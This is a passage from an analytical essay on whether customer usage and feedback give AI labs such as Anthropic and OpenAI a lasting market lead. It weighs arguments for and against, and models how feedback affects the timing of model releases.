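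Weaker sales have several possible causes besides weaker models, including the data-retention rule and competition from OpenAI. The whole market may also have cooled. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*, reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September, below the nearly $70 billion investors had expected. Anthropic was finishing stronger internal models during the same months, so its research didn't slow along with its sales. The quarter is evidence against a self-reinforcing advantage in the market, but we can learn little from it about how fast feedback improves models.

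Google is an older counterexample. Asoni and colleagues point out that Google was the clear technical leader in the 2010s and had popular products that collected data, but OpenAI overtook it with ChatGPT. In these cases, a big audience was neither necessary for getting near the frontier nor sufficient for leading it. We can't tell from these cases how much an audience helped, because the companies also differed in chips, staff and strategy, and we can't observe how Anthropic would have done without its customers.

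### The case for a lasting lead

The best argument for a lasting lead is about rare, difficult work. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from users' corrections, argues that as leading models become equally good at common tasks, companies will compete on how well their models handle unusual requirements and private business rules that appear nowhere on the internet. People who use a product daily constantly bring it such cases. The model that handles them best attracts more professionals, who bring more of them. The paper calls this a "strategic moat". Klein and colleagues' results for rare searches give this argument some support.

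Kartik Hosanagar, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks a stock of private data gives only a temporary lead, according to Knowledge at Wharton. BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained on its own data, beat GPT-3 at financial tasks, but newer general models overtook it within a year. In his view, a company needs a product that keeps turning users' actions into rewards for training. Such a product also answers the objection that data goes stale, since the company with the most users keeps collecting the most new data.

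There are good replies to both. The private business rules that *Echo* describes belong largely to companies whose contracts forbid the lab from training on them. In the most powerful form of Hosanagar's loop, the model writes code, runs tests and learns from the results without human feedback, which a lab with no customers can also do. MBI Deep Dives leans towards data as the most likely source of a lasting lead, but concedes that the coding loop is less than a year old and that rivals may still have time to respond.

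Usage can also protect a lab without improving its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market in which companies adapt a lab's model for their own users. The more a company uses one model, the cheaper it becomes to adapt that model again, so companies tend to stay with the model they have. Regulators should care about this kind of lead, but an incumbent could keep its customers this way even as its model fell behind.

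### The case against

People who doubt that the lead will last point to how quickly earlier leads disappeared. Asoni and colleagues describe how OpenAI seemed to be pulling far ahead of its competitors in 2023. By autumn 2024, many models had matched or passed GPT-4 on MMLU, then a standard test of general knowledge, even though ChatGPT had far more users than any of them. They conclude that the feedback loops that worried regulators of search engines are "largely absent" from generative AI. Three of the four have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases in AI, and the fourth later joined an advisory council at Anthropic, so readers may want to check their conclusion against other evidence.

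In *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?*, Hagiu and Wright (2025) also think that ChatGPT probably can't rely on users' data to dominate its market. From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* gives a reason. OpenAI's early work with human feedback was a breakthrough, but other companies could train on ChatGPT's answers, and people posted so many of those answers online that ChatGPT's style became part of everybody's training data.

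The best reply is that this evidence comes from chatbots, where feedback is vague and answers are easy to copy. Asoni and colleagues themselves warn that the loops could return as companies use more private data to adapt their models. A competitor also can't copy a model that its owner hasn't released, and a long piece of agent work is harder to copy than an answer. The doubters' case is stronger for general abilities, which several labs reached by different routes, than for a specialised coding or accounting product.

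Feedback can even help newcomers. Gans argues in *Is market power in AI inevitable?* that incumbents benefit most from their stock of training data, and that a challenger can catch up by using feedback from a small group of active users. Diminishing returns support this. On the curve with an exponent of 0.1, going from 1,000 useful corrections to 10,000 cuts errors by the same percentage as going from 10 million to 100 million, but 9,000 more corrections are much easier to find than 90 million more.

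A lab's lead from customer usage lasts only if customers do work that competitors can't easily simulate, let the lab learn from it, and keep bringing new problems faster than solutions to the old ones spread. Independent programmers came close to meeting all these conditions in 2026. Most chat users didn't bring work that was hard to simulate, and most large companies didn't let labs learn from theirs.

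### What sets the pace of releases

Even useful feedback brings the next release forward only if the lab would otherwise have had to wait for it. Suppose a new model takes 120 days of experiments and training, followed by 30 days of safety tests, and the lab needs 40 days to collect customers' feedback while the experiments are running. The model comes out after 150 days. Collecting the feedback in 20 days instead wouldn't change that, though it might make the model slightly better. If more research computing shortens the first stage to 90 days, the model comes out after 120 days. Feedback could also shorten that stage by helping researchers skip experiments that aren't worth running.

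Frontier models seem to fit this picture. Anthropic had three unreleased models in December 2026, so a lack of customer feedback evidently didn't stop it from building them. Safety reviews, the cost of serving the models or a wish to keep them from competitors may have delayed their release, and outsiders can't tell which mattered most. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made promises that should keep it from releasing a model on the basis of enthusiastic feedback alone.

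More traffic could, however, directly make smaller product updates more frequent, because Cursor's live training and Meta's live tests both had to wait for customers' reactions.

A lab can therefore be ahead in research and still release its models later. If feedback puts a lab a month and a half ahead, but its safety review takes two months longer than its competitor's, it will release the improved model later than its competitor does. The lab's own researchers may be able to use the model in the meantime, and if it is good at AI research, those two extra months could be worth more than the feedback was.
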